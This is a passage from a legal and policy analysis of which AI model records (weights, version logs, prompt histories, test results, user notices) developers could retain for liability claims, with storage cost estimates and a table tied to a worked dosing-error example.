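A thief who copied a retired model's weights could run it without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. The model bill also lists security against weight theft among the factors that show whether a model is defective, so a developer that stored the weights carelessly could increase its own liability. Keeping the weights encrypted on computers with no internet connection would reduce the risk, and slower access would matter little for a model that a court might order tested once in ten years.

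Storing a model's weights is cheap. If version A's weights take up two terabytes and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping them for ten years would cost $4,800. Keeping the model in service is far more expensive. If it needed sixteen chips at $2 an hour each, running it for a year would cost about $280,000, while a three-day test would cost about $2,300. A rule requiring developers to be able to run a model on request would therefore cost much less than one requiring them to keep it in service. Developers would also have to preserve the software and have suitable chips, which may be hard to find after ten years.

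Small firms would find the paperwork harder than the storage. The EU lets small and medium-sized companies complete a simplified form for high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments extended this to slightly larger companies. The model bill has no equivalent for small developers, since anyone who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model counts as a frontier developer. A small company that only builds an app on another company's model can't store the weights because it never receives them, but it can record the model's identifier, its own system prompt and the date of each change at almost no cost.

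#### Records that help the other side

Every record can become evidence against the company that kept it, so lawyers have a reason to recommend short retention periods. Documents that show what a developer knew, such as the June tests, are the most damaging. But records can also help the developer. The version log would defeat a claim that version B's error harmed someone in May 2027, when version B was not in service. Stored weights could show that a doctored screenshot contains an answer the model almost never gives. In the EU, the developer may need the weights to rebut a presumption that its product was defective.

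A law that sets the same retention periods for all developers reduces the advantage of deleting records early. The argument for long periods is strongest for records that cost little to store and contain no personal data. Developers could keep version logs, configuration histories and test results for ten years after a model's last day of service, so that these records still exist when most claims expire. Conversations should have much shorter retention periods unless a user asks the developer to keep them or reports an injury.

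The table matches each record to the questions in the worked example. It treats the assistant as a general-purpose model that also operates in the EU. The last column shows which duties already exist and which follow only from the arguments about proof and warnings.

| Record | Legal question it answers | Required by law, or only by the argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Version log, with the dates of each alias change | Which version answered claimants 1, 2 and 3, and whether the ten-year limit runs from March or July 2027 | Partly required: companies that signed the EU Code must keep earlier model documentation, but no law demands a full alias log |
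| Prompt and filter history | Whether a filter could have stopped claimant 2's wrong dose, and whether the chain's own prompt contributed to claimant 4's | Required only for EU high-risk systems, from August 2028 for medical devices; otherwise only the argument |
| Test results | When the developer knew of the old error, and whether it tested children's doses before claimant 3's injury | Partly required: EU model documentation must include evaluation results, but no general-purpose rule demands dosing tests |
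| User notices, with dates and recipients | Whether the developer warned claimant 2, and whether the chain knew of the error before claimant 4's injury | Only the argument |
| Weights | How often version B misstates children's doses, which is claimant 3's main problem | Only the argument, until a lawsuit is foreseeable or an authority orders the developer to keep them |
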